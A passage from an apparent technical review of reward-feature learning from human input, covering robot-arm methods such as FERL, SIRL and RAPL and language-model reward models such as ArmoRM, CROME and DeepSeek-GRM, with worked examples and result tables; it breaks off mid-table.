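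The network is trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which here compares one feature's value in two states instead of the reward of two whole trajectories. If P is the predicted probability that the first state has the higher value, an ordered pair has the usual comparison loss, −log P. For an equivalent pair, the loss is −log P − log(1 − P), which is lowest when P is 0.5 and the values are equal. Equivalent pairs are much rarer than ordered ones, so training repeats them and gives them ten times the weight.

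Once the feature exists, the robot uses the person's push to update the feature's weight in the reward. If a push lowers the trajectory's total closeness to the laptop from 6 to 4, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to −0.2, so the reward now penalises closeness. The robot plans a new trajectory with this reward and continues the task.

An average trace in the experiments had 31 states, or 39 according to *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the earlier paper on the method. With 31 states, ten traces yield 4,650 ordered pairs. These pairs contain less information than 4,650 separate answers would, because in a trace of ten states the nine comparisons between neighbours imply the other 36. Each pair concerns a single feature, so the robot doesn't have to work out what matters and how much it matters at the same time, as it does with demonstrations. Traces also pass through bad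 states that a good demonstration avoids, such as a mug directly over the laptop.

The order of the states doesn't determine how quickly the feature falls between them. Closeness and the square of closeness rank all states identically, but a reward that weighs closeness against the tilt of the mug can favour different routes depending on which one φ resembles. The experiments measured the squared error between the learned and true feature values, which can reveal such a difference.

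### How well the taught features worked

The researchers first taught six features to a real seven-joint robot arm. The first four were height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, which covered a larger zone in front of the person than at the side. The fifth was closeness to a laptop that was in a new place during the test. The sixth was high above either of two objects and lower between them. The researchers collected 20 traces for each of the first four features and 40 for each of the last two, then trained networks on subsets of these traces. They tested the networks on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

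Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature for two objects needed more, and even then the network learned only its general shape, apparently because of irrelevant inputs. The network received 27 coordinates for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects. When the researchers gave it only the nine that mattered, it learned the details too. Adding the hand's orientation to the 27 coordinates made the features for personal space and the moved laptop significantly worse. Teaching features separately therefore doesn't remove spurious correlations. A network learning closeness to a laptop can still rely on the angle of the hand if the person always holds the arm the same way.

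The researchers then compared rewards built on taught features with rewards from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learned everything from demonstrations. In the first tests, the robot lacked one of three features, and one of the two it had was irrelevant. The baseline also received the two known features. It learned from up to ten demonstrations, averaging 61 states each, while FERL learned from the same number of traces, plus pushes to set the weights. FERL's reward was closer to the true one with every amount of data, whichever feature was missing. It also improved steadily with more data, while the baseline's didn't improve consistently. The researchers also used each reward to plan trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and those planned with FERL's reward scored better on the true reward.

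In the second set, the robot started with no features, and the rewards depended on one, two or three. For each feature in the reward, FERL learned from up to ten traces and one demonstration, and the baseline from up to ten demonstrations. When only height above the table mattered, the baseline eventually did as well as FERL. With two or three features, FERL's rewards were more accurate and produced better trajectories.

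These comparisons gave FERL an advantage, because every true reward was a weighted sum of the features that the researchers taught. FERL started with the right form, while the baseline had to learn it. A harder test would use preferences that don't fit such a sum, such as those of someone who minds a tilted mug only near the laptop.

### Features taught by other people

Experts taught all of those features. In a user study, 12 people new to the method practised for ten minutes on another feature, then each gave ten traces for the table, laptop and personal-space features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and experts wasn't significant (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. All the participants had a technical background,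 and 11 of the 12 were men.

When the robot lacked only one feature, rewards with a user's feature still clearly beat the baseline, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations on the real arm. But FERL had no significant advantage when users taught all the features. The researchers attribute this to noise in the features and suggest that traces on a real arm would be cleaner. That is likely, since several participants complained that the mouse made it hard to show what they meant. Experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, so the study didn't test whether ordinary users could teach a whole reward.

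Someone also has to decide whether a new feature is good enough to keep. The researchers propose checking whether it raises the robot's confidence in the original correction, or showing the person examples of the resulting behaviour. They tested neither, but the survey gives some support for asking the person. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results.

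### Teaching features that work from a camera

FERL's networks received exact positions of the joints and objects. A robot in a kitchen usually has only a camera, and learning a feature from images takes far more data than a person can provide. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, get around this with a simulator, which has both the exact positions and the camera's view of every scene. Their method has three stages:

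1. The person labels simulated scenes with 1 if a concept applies, such as "the mug is near the can", and 0 if it doesn't. A small network learns the concept from the exact positions, angles and sizes of the objects.
2. The small network labels 80,000 random scenes without further help from the person.
3. A larger network learns from those labels to recognise the concept in point clouds, which are the sets of 3D points that a depth camera records. This network runs on the real robot.

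The choice of scenes for the first stage matters. For most of the nine concepts tested, random scenes contained only about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones, since two objects in random places are rarely one above the other. The robot mixes random scenes with scenes where its current network is least certain and small variations on examples it already has. It also asks three general questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters, and drops the inputs that the answers rule out. This sped up learning for all nine concepts. It would be a natural addition to FERL, where irrelevant inputs were a problem.

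After 500 labels, which an expert could give in about ten minutes, the camera network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts. A network trained directly on point clouds with the same labels eventually reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts, which depend mainly on the objects' positions. It did no better than chance on the other six, such as whether a mug is upright.

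Half the test scenes were positive, which makes 80% accuracy look better than it would be in use. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time on both positive and negative scenes, and there are 80 positive scenes for every 1,000 negative ones. It will accept 64 positive scenes and 200 negative ones, so only about a quarter of those it accepts are right. Planning adds to the problem because it favours positions that the network scores too highly. When Bobu and colleagues had the robot move simulated objects to satisfy a concept, it succeeded more than half the time, but with some of the concepts learned directly from point clouds it succeeded barely 10% of the time.

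A program supplied the labels in these experiments. Randomly flipping 1% to 10% of them did limited damage, but flipping 25% did a lot. People's mistakes are less random, and the method could amplify them. If a person always labels slightly tilted mugs as upright, the small network learns this mistake and repeats it across the 80,000 scenes. Bobu and colleagues also tested the learned concepts on a real robot arm. It found good positions for unfamiliar objects but sometimes knocked the object it was moving into the other one, because the search didn't check for collisions.

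### Features that are hard to trace

Traces can teach a feature that is highest in the middle of a physical range. If a person likes the mug at medium height, they can start there and make some traces upwards and others downwards. Traces are harder to use when no single movement runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. For the feature with two objects, the researchers had to start some traces between the objects, where the value is only moderately high, and tell the robot what percentage of the full range that value was. This brings back some of the numerical labelling that traces were meant to avoid.

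Strict rules also cause problems. Suppose the mug must never be over the laptop, but any position off it is equally good. In a trace of ten states with the first three over the laptop, only 21 (3 × 7) of the 45 ordered pairs are true. The other 24 rank one state above another when both have the same value. The network will tend to learn a gradual slope, and the arm will make wide detours around the laptop when it only had to avoid passing over it. The simulator's yes-or-no labels fit this kind of rule better.

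Low confidence can also come from a careless person or, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, from a wrong model of human behaviour, as with the people who lowered the cup gradually. In FERL, such a false alarm makes the robot stop the task and ask the person to teach a feature it may already have. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms, but the robot then fails to notice more of the features it lacks and attributes the person's input to the features it has.

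To answer the robot's request, the person also has to know which feature they were correcting. The 12 participants in the user study knew because the researchers described each feature and showed them a 3D picture of it. Nobody has tested FERL with people who had to identify the feature themselves after pushing an arm away. The researchers give comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way. Someone may flinch whenever the arm swings past without knowing whether its speed, noise or distance is the cause, and so not know where to begin a trace.

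## How can a representation be learned from judgements of similarity and preference?

Someone who flinches when the arm swings past may not know which feature bothers them, but can probably still say whether two swings feel alike. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, builds a representation from such judgements. Unlike feature traces, the method captures all the features at once. It assumes that people find two behaviours similar when every feature that matters is similar, even if the movements look different, and find them different when any of those features differs.

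In a similarity query, a person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, its embedding, and training moves the embeddings until their distances agree with the answers. If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is

max(d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₁,N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₂,N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the two similar trajectories are closer to each other than either is to N, by a margin of at least α.

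Suppose the arm carries a level mug left around the laptop, then right around it, then straight over it on nearly the same path as the left-hand carry. An untrained network may put the left-hand carry closest to the one over the laptop, because their paths almost coincide. Let the squared distances be 4 between left and right, 3 between left and over, and 6 between right and over, with a margin of 1. The person pairs the left-hand and right-hand carries, so the loss is

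max(4 − 3 + 1, 0) + max(4 − 6 + 1, 0) = 2 + 0 = 2.

Only the first term is above zero, so training brings the left-hand and right-hand carries closer together and pushes the left-hand carry away from the one over the laptop. Once the three distances reach, say, 1, 5 and 6, both terms are zero and this answer has no further effect.

The answers don't show which carry is better, because replacing clearance with its opposite, closeness, would leave all the distances the same. To learn a reward, the robot freezes φ and asks a user which trajectory in each pair they prefer. A second network then learns that user's reward from the embeddings, using the Bradley–Terry model. For another user, the robot keeps φ and trains only a new second network.

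### Recovering four known features

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL on simulated people who judged trajectories by four known features. In GridRobot, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid, and the features are its distances from a laptop and two obstacles and the size of its final tilt. In JacoRobot, a seven-jointed arm moves above a table near a laptop and a person, and the features are height above the table, uprightness, distance from the laptop and distance from the person. A trajectory consists of 19 numbers in GridRobot and 2,037 in JacoRobot. The simulated person answered each similarity query without error by calculating which two trajectories were closest in the four features.

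They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding:

- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress trajectories and reconstruct them, without human input;
- pretraining on the preferences of one ideal user who weighs all four features equally;
- pretraining on the preferences of 10 or 50 users with different weights;
- a random embedding, from a network with untrained weights.

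SIRL and the preference methods received the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000. This slightly favours SIRL, because a similarity question has three possible answers and a preference question has two.

The first measure, feature prediction error, is the squared error of a linear regression that predicts the four true features from the frozen embedding. It resembles the error term in the alignment score ψ, but uses trajectories that the regression has not seen. The second measure, test preference accuracy, is how many unseen comparisons a trained reward network predicts correctly. Bobu and colleagues trained one on 10 to 190 comparisons for each of 20 new users with random weights.

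With enough queries, SIRL had the lowest feature prediction error and the highest preference accuracy in both worlds. In GridRobot, the number of similarity queries hardly affected preference accuracy. In JacoRobot, SIRL's rewards after 100 queries were no better than chance unless the network had first been trained as a VAE. With 1,000 queries, the VAE pretraining hurt performance, probably because reconstructing 2,037 correlated numbers trains the network to store much that doesn't matter to people.

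### Why a random embedding beat preference pretraining

The random embedding was often better than the embeddings pretrained on preferences. When measuring preference accuracy, Bobu and colleagues let the embeddings of every method except SIRL keep changing during reward learning, because those methods did better that way. The random embedding was therefore random only at the start, and was in effect an ordinary network learning a user's reward from scratch, so pretraining on other people's preferences was often worse than no pretraining.

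Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference pretraining picks up features that correlate with the answers in its data but aren't what people care about. A new reward network that starts from the pretrained representation then has to undo this bias, which a randomly initialised network doesn't have.

A second problem arises even when the data contain no spurious correlations. A single user's answers depend only on the total reward, so a network can predict them perfectly without representing each feature separately. For a user who weighs clearance and uprightness equally, a carry with a clearance of 1 and a tipped mug has the same total as a carry with a clearance of 0 and a level mug, so the embedding may put both in the same place. If the next user weighs clearance at 2 and uprightness at 1, the carries should score 2 and 1, but a reward network on the frozen embedding can't give them different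 scores if the embedding has merged them.

Pretraining on more people makes it harder to merge the features, but leaves less data per person. With 1,000 answers in total, 10 people give 100 each and 50 people give only 20 each. In GridRobot, pretraining on 10 people recovered the features better than pretraining on one, while pretraining on 50 did worse than a random embedding. Similarity queries avoid this trade-off as long as different people find the same things similar.

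### Similarity answers from real people

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. They simplified JacoRobot to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. Afterwards each person received a scenario, such as the arm needing to stay high to avoid smoke in the kitchen, and answered 100 preference queries according to it.

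The pooled embedding predicted the two features about twice as well as a random one (p < 0.0001). Its advantage in preference accuracy was also statistically significant (p = 0.025), but much smaller than in simulation. The researchers partly blame the interface, since some participants judged similarity differently when they rotated the view. Both methods improved slightly when simulated answers replaced the real ones, so noise in the preferences also contributed.

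The researchers tested whether the embedding works for someone who didn't help train it. They left out each person in turn, trained it on the other nine and used it to learn the tenth person's reward. Accuracy was almost the same as before and still better than with a random embedding (p = 0.043).

However, the researchers had described the two features to all ten participants, including the held-out person, before the queries began, and they acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" people's representations. The study is good evidence that people can convey features through similarity judgements when they know what to look for, but it provides much less evidence about people who have never put their concerns into words, for whom the method would be most useful.

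Some participants also struggled to weigh the two features against each other, which suggests that similarity isn't entirely separate from preference. Suppose carry A differs from carry B only in clearance, and from carry C only in tilt. Someone who worries about the laptop will pair A with C, while someone who worries about spills will pair A with B. Combining their answers in one dataset trains the embedding on conflicting judgements. Bobu and colleagues suggest using the current estimate of the features to choose later queries, so that fewer features change at once.

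### Preferences as distances between videos

SIRL received exact positions, but a robot with a camera receives images. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start from a vision network that has already learned from a large collection of photographs. They adjust it with human rankings, in a method called representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL):

1. A person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst.
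2. The method treats the best video as an anchor and assumes that the second-best resembles it more than the worst does. Training adjusts the network's last layer until the distances between videos fit this assumption.
3. The robot then practises the task, and earns more reward the more closely its video matches an expert demonstration in the new representation.

If the person ranks video i above j and j above k, the model gives this answer the probability

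exp(−d(i,j)) / (exp(−d(i,j)) + exp(−d(i,k))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with negative distances in place of rewards. The distance d comes from optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. Each frame becomes a point in the representation, and the frames of a video share a total weight of 1. A transport plan specifies how much weight to move from each frame of one video to each frame of the other, and d is the total work of the plan that requires the least.

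Suppose the robot's video and the expert's video have two frames each, and each frame has a weight of 0.5. The transport cost from the robot's first frame is 0.1 to the expert's first frame and 0.9 to the expert's second. From the robot's second frame, the costs to the same two frames are 0.8 and 0.2. The plan with the lowest total cost matches first with first and second with second, for a total of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The reward for each frame is minus its share of this cost, so the robot gets −0.05 for the first frame and −0.1 for the second. The plan ignores the order of the frames, so the robot's video would earn the same total reward if it were played backwards.

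Tian and colleagues used simulated people who ranked videos by a known reward. The agent had two tasks in a simple two-dimensional world. In one, it had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. In the other, it had to push two objects at once instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL trained policies that did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, with success rates of roughly 80% on the first task and 60% on the second. A reward model that learned to score images directly from the same rankings was nearly as good as RAPL at telling liked videos from disliked ones.

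The gap was much larger with a simulated Franka robot arm that had to push two objects together. RAPL's policies succeeded about 70% of the time, again matching policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on the direct reward model succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Optimal-transport rewards built on other vision networks also failed, even with a network trained on 500 demonstrations of the task, so the transport formula alone doesn't explain RAPL's success.

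The direct reward model based its scores partly on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied mostly on the objects and the goal. Doubling the direct model's data to 300 rankings made it rely slightly more on the objects and improved the policies trained with it, but RAPL still performed much better with 150. RAPL reached about 58% success with 50 rankings and 45% with 25.

RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to compare the robot's videos with. The other optimal-transport rewards used the same ten and still failed, so RAPL's advantage over them comes from its learned representation. The direct reward model had no demonstrations. Across 100 videos, RAPL's reward had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the true reward, compared with 0.38 for the direct model's. That is a modest difference for such different policies, and the demonstrations may account for some of RAPL's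 lead over the direct model.

### A different robot and real people

If the representation depends on the objects more than on the arm, the reward should also work for another robot. Tian and colleagues learned the representation from videos of a Franka arm and used the reward to train a Kuka arm on the same simulated task, so little changed besides the arm. The Kuka did about as well as when it trained on the true reward, while rewards from the other methods produced almost no successes. In the two-dimensional world, they learned a reward from videos of a short stick and used it to train a longer one. Success at pushing the objects together rose from about 60% to about 80%, because the longer stick suits the task better. A policy copied from the short stick might not have used the extra length.

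The follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used real human rankings and a real Franka arm. The arm had already learned each of three tasks from 100 demonstrations, but often did them in ways the user disliked. For example, it grasped a cup by the inside or squeezed a bag of chips in the middle. The user ranked videos of the arm 20 times per task. RAPL learned a reward from these 20 rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial ones, which were then used to fine-tune the policy by direct preference optimisation.

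The table shows the share of 15 test arrangements in which the user approved of the arm's behaviour. The direct reward models used artificial rankings as well as rankings made by hand, while the method in the last column used only rankings made by hand.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Direct reward model, 20 rankings | Direct reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
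| Pick up the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place the fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pick up the chips by the bag's edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL and the hand-made rankings both average 0.67 over the three tasks, which is the basis for the claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human data. With only 15 arrangements, a single trial changes a score by about 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 means little. RAPL's advantage over the direct reward model with 20 rankings is much larger. RAPL also saves a lot of time, since Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

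### Do SIRL and RAPL disagree about preferences?

Preference pretraining often hurt performance in SIRL's simulations, yet RAPL learned a good representation from a small number of preference rankings. Most of this conflict arises because SIRL's representation had to support rewards for 20 new users, while RAPL's had to support only the reward behind its own training data. RAPL could therefore safely merge any features that didn't have to be separate to represent that reward.

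The mug example shows what each kind of question reveals. With weights of 2 for clearance and 1 for uprightness, consider three carries:

| Carry | Clearance | Uprightness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop, mug level | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Over the laptop, mug level | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Around the laptop, mug tipped | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A preference ranking places the first carry above the other two, which tie. It shows which behaviour is good, but a representation could put the two bad carries in the same place and still fit the ranking. Someone who judges similarity by plain distance in the two features would pair the first two carries, which have a squared distance of 0.25. The two bad carries are the furthest apart, at 1.25. Similarity judgements therefore keep the two kinds of mistake separate, which a user who weights the features differently may need, but they don't show that either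 is a mistake.

RAPL's experiments, like SIRL's, show a weakness in learning rewards directly from preferences. The direct reward model used the same rankings and the same pretrained vision network as RAPL, but it still learned to score irrelevant parts of the image. RAPL instead used the rankings to learn distances in its representation, and used the demonstrations to define success.

*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) compares several methods, including one that learns a representation from preferences and scores a state by its distance from a goal. The paper points out that this method is ordinary preference-based reward learning with a reward that can never be positive. An unrestricted reward model can give an unfamiliar image an arbitrarily high score, and a policy may find that image. A score based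 on distance is highest at the goal or the demonstration. The policy can still exploit the model by finding a bad state that the network places close to a good one, but it can't score higher than a perfect match.

The two designs also differ in how many weights had to be learned. RAPL trained only a layer of roughly 16,000 weights on top of a pretrained network. In JacoRobot, the networks started from random weights, and the first layer alone had about 2 million. Preference pretraining in SIRL might have done better if it had also started from a pretrained network.

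The experiments don't show whether RAPL's representation would work for a second user. A direct test would be to train it for someone who wants objects pushed together, freeze it, and then use it to learn the reward of someone who wants them pushed one at a time. Tian and colleagues list feedback from several people as future work. If the test failed, RAPL would need new rankings for each kind of user, whereas SIRL's 1,000 similarity answers can serve many users, who then give only preferences.

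### Similarity data from ordinary use

Answering similarity queries is extra work that doesn't benefit the user until much later. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) collect similar data while people customise a robot, without telling them what to care about. Their 25 participants chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small home robot that helps find lost items. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot.

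The method assumes that the options a person tries share something that the ignored ones lack. It forms triplets from two options in one group (tried or ignored) and one in the other, and trains the network with the same loss as SIRL. Each person tried about 73 options, spending an average of nine seconds on each. People sometimes tried an option just to see what the robot could do, so a single choice is weak evidence of their taste, but the method pools everyone's choices.

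Dennler and colleagues tested the embeddings on rankings from 42 new people. For videos and sounds, a network trained both on exploratory choices and to reconstruct its input predicted the rankings most accurately. For head movements, it tied with a network trained on exploratory choices alone and with a random embedding.

They also measured how quickly a linear reward model could learn each person's taste, using five embedding sizes for each kind of signal. Some version of their method did best in 13 of the 15 cases. Going by the scores they list, exploratory choices alone beat a VAE in only 6 cases, but adding them to the VAE improved it in 11. The human data were most useful for correcting features that the network had learned from the signals themselves. Bobu and colleagues likewise expected similarity queries to work best alongside self-supervised learning, though starting from a VAE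 hurt SIRL in JacoRobot.

### Similarity to a set of preferred examples

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) use preferences to group trajectories, mainly to cope with wrong preference labels. Their method, SARA, puts the preferred trajectory from each compared pair in one set and the rejected one in another. A network learns to give random subsets of the preferred set similar embeddings, and to separate them from subsets of the rejected set. The reward for a new trajectory is its similarity to the embedding of the whole preferred set. A few wrongly labelled trajectories have little influence, because they don't resemble the majority.

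When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20% of the human labels in a task with a simulated hopping robot, the score of SARA's policies fell only from 84.7 to 82.9. The score of policies trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model fell from 74.5 to 49.8. Over six tasks and four levels of label noise, SARA scored higher than that model in 16 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 5.5 points. When they kept the contrastive training but applied it to individual trajectories and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward on top, most results were worse. The robustness therefore seems to come more from averaging over sets than from contrastive learning.

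Splitting up the pairs also discards information. A mediocre carry goes into the winning set if it was paired with a worse one and into the losing set if it was paired with a better one. This matters most when the labels are accurate. On a dataset with many expert trajectories and no added noise, the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.6 against SARA's 80.5. Rajaram and colleagues recommend SARA for unreliable labels, not as a general replacement. All their policies learned from fixed datasets, which tests the reward on new behaviour less severely than letting a policy explore would.

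Two papers from 2026 separate the representation from the person's preferences much as SIRL does. *Improving through Interaction* learns a linear reward from rankings, using trajectory features that can be hand-made or learned with a VAE or contrastive learning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* trains its shared encoder without people's labels, so wrong labels can't distort the encoder, but the paper acknowledges that unlabelled trajectories don't specify which features to preserve.

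## Can the features that matter be stated in words?

Similarity judgements suit people who can't name the features they use. But people often can, and "keep the mug away from my laptop" takes two seconds to say. This instruction indicates which parts of the scene matter, though not how wide a detour is worth making.

### Filtering what a robot observes

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use an instruction to cut down a robot's observations before it learns from them. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), has three steps:

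1. Software turns the camera image into a list of the objects in view, with their colours and positions.
2. A language model, GPT-4, receives the instruction and answers yes or no for each kind of object and colour, according to whether it matters for the task.
3. An image editor produces a mask, which marks the relevant objects and blanks out everything else.

A policy then learns from demonstrations by imitation, with the mask as its input.

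Peng and colleagues tested LGA on 13 simulated tasks, such as picking up "something to drink water out of", in a world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Policies trained on the masks succeeded more often than those trained on whole images, with any number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. The masks also helped when colours changed or a distracting object appeared. Eighteen people also listed the relevant features by hand. Their lists led to similar performance, but writing them took significantly longer than correcting GPT-4's.

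The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. On a real Spot, a walking robot with an arm, most failures came from software that found an object but described it wrongly.

LGA learns a policy, so it inherits the limits of imitation. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a reward model, using the mug and laptop task. The state is 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop, table and person.

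1. Someone demonstrates a carry and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. GPT-4o marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant.
3. A network that receives the state and the instruction learns a reward from the demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
4. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the network by the amount its reward changes.

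Suppose GPT-4o marks the person's position as irrelevant, and adding noise to that position lowers the reward from 2.0 to 1.7. The penalty is 0.3 times a fixed weight, and training reduces it by making the network's reward depend less on where the person stands.

A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a wrong mask would delete information that the reward depends on. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. In simulation, deleting numbers according to GPT-4o's masks worked badly, while the penalty still improved on a network without masks. The network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to rank trajectories as well as the one trained with the penalty.

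Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a real robot arm. On preferences outside the training data, the masked reward's regret was 44.8% lower than the unmasked network's, and 59.4% lower when the masks were perfect. But they only used each reward to pick the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories. An arm that plans its own movements could run into errors in the reward that don't show up on any recorded trajectory.

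### Asking people why

People can also give their words after a choice, as a reason for it. In an experiment by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared clips of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal. They picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small network learned to output a reward for each step and to predict the reasons for the preferred clip. Its loss is

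preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the regularisation penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps. The policy receives only the reward output. The reasons can affect that output because both outputs share a hidden layer, so the reasons help to train φ in r = g(φ).

The dataset had 350 comparisons. Nayak and colleagues trained reward models with and without each extra loss, then froze them. They trained policies on the task's ordinary reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators then compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy produced them.

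| Reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.1 | Annotators' preference, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

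Adding reasons worked better than using choices alone, but regularisation, which requires nothing from people, did better still in all four columns. When reasons were added to a model that already had regularisation, success rose at one weight and fell at the other, and the annotators hardly noticed a difference. The robot did keep further from obstacles, with clearance rising from 1.80 to 1.99 at the lower weight and from 2.05 to 2.18 at the higher one.

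The reasons may have worked partly as another form of regularisation, by giving a small network something else to fit. Training on randomly shuffled reasons would test this. The network also received hand-picked features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it didn't have to learn from raw observations what "safe clearance" refers to.

### Scoring named attributes

For language models, an engineer can name the features inside the reward model itself. The best-known example is ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B, froze its encoder and replaced the single score:

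1. A linear layer predicts 19 ratings for an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns from eight datasets that rate such attributes separately.
2. A small gating network uses the prompt to give each attribute a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Safety can then count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little in a maths question.
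3. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The gating network learns its weights from pairwise comparisons.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model whose encoder it used and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. On the harder chat questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. The frozen encoder must already have held much of the necessary information, though the new layers also learned from extra data. Yang and colleagues' frozen encoders did badly, but they came straight from a language model and had never been trained to judge answers.

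Naming the attributes may also change how the network computes its score. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through the layers half of the final score difference between two answers appears. In Skywork, which gives a single score, this happened about 90% of the way through for every attribute tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM's gating network is a plausible cause, but the two models differ in other ways.

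### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Ratings don't stop a reward model from confusing attributes that usually occur together, such as accuracy and length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore create answers that break such links. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy.
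2. It rewrites the answer to make one attribute better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Two answers about diabetes are equally useless as replies to a question about the French Revolution, so length and layout shouldn't separate their scores.
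4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training uses only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The loss for a tie has the same form as the loss for equivalent pairs in feature traces, so it is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes in advance, which is the method's main attraction.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, CROME raised the RewardBench score of a Bradley–Terry reward model from 79.1 to 85.5. An earlier method of adding artificial pairs, RRM, reached 83.5. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where CROME scored 84.1 and RRM scored 73.1. CROME did slightly worse than RRM on hard chat questions. Leaving out the ties gave worse results than using any of the kinds of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried.

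Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME with best-of-n optimisation, using GPT-4 to compare the answers it selected with those selected by an ordinary reward model. With n = 4, CROME's choice won 28% of comparisons, lost 14% and tied the rest. With n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. CROME won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its win rate grew because there were fewer ties. This weakens Srivastava and colleagues' interpretation of the growth as a sign of robustness to rare irrelevant features. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, CROME's advantage did grow with n. Choosing from 32 answers is still mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 2.5.

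### Writing the criteria before scoring

ArmoRM uses the same 19 attributes for every question, but a generative reward model can write new criteria each time. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), receives a question with one or more answers and writes principles for judging them. It then critiques the answers based on those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of +1 when it scores the truly best answer highest and −1 otherwise.

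Because the text varies from run to run, engineers can run the model many times and add up the scores. They can also use another reward model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, to discard the half of the runs it rates least reliable. The table gives percentage accuracy on benchmarks with different kinds of question.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correct answers | RMB |
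|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| Single score, same base model as DeepSeek-GRM | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
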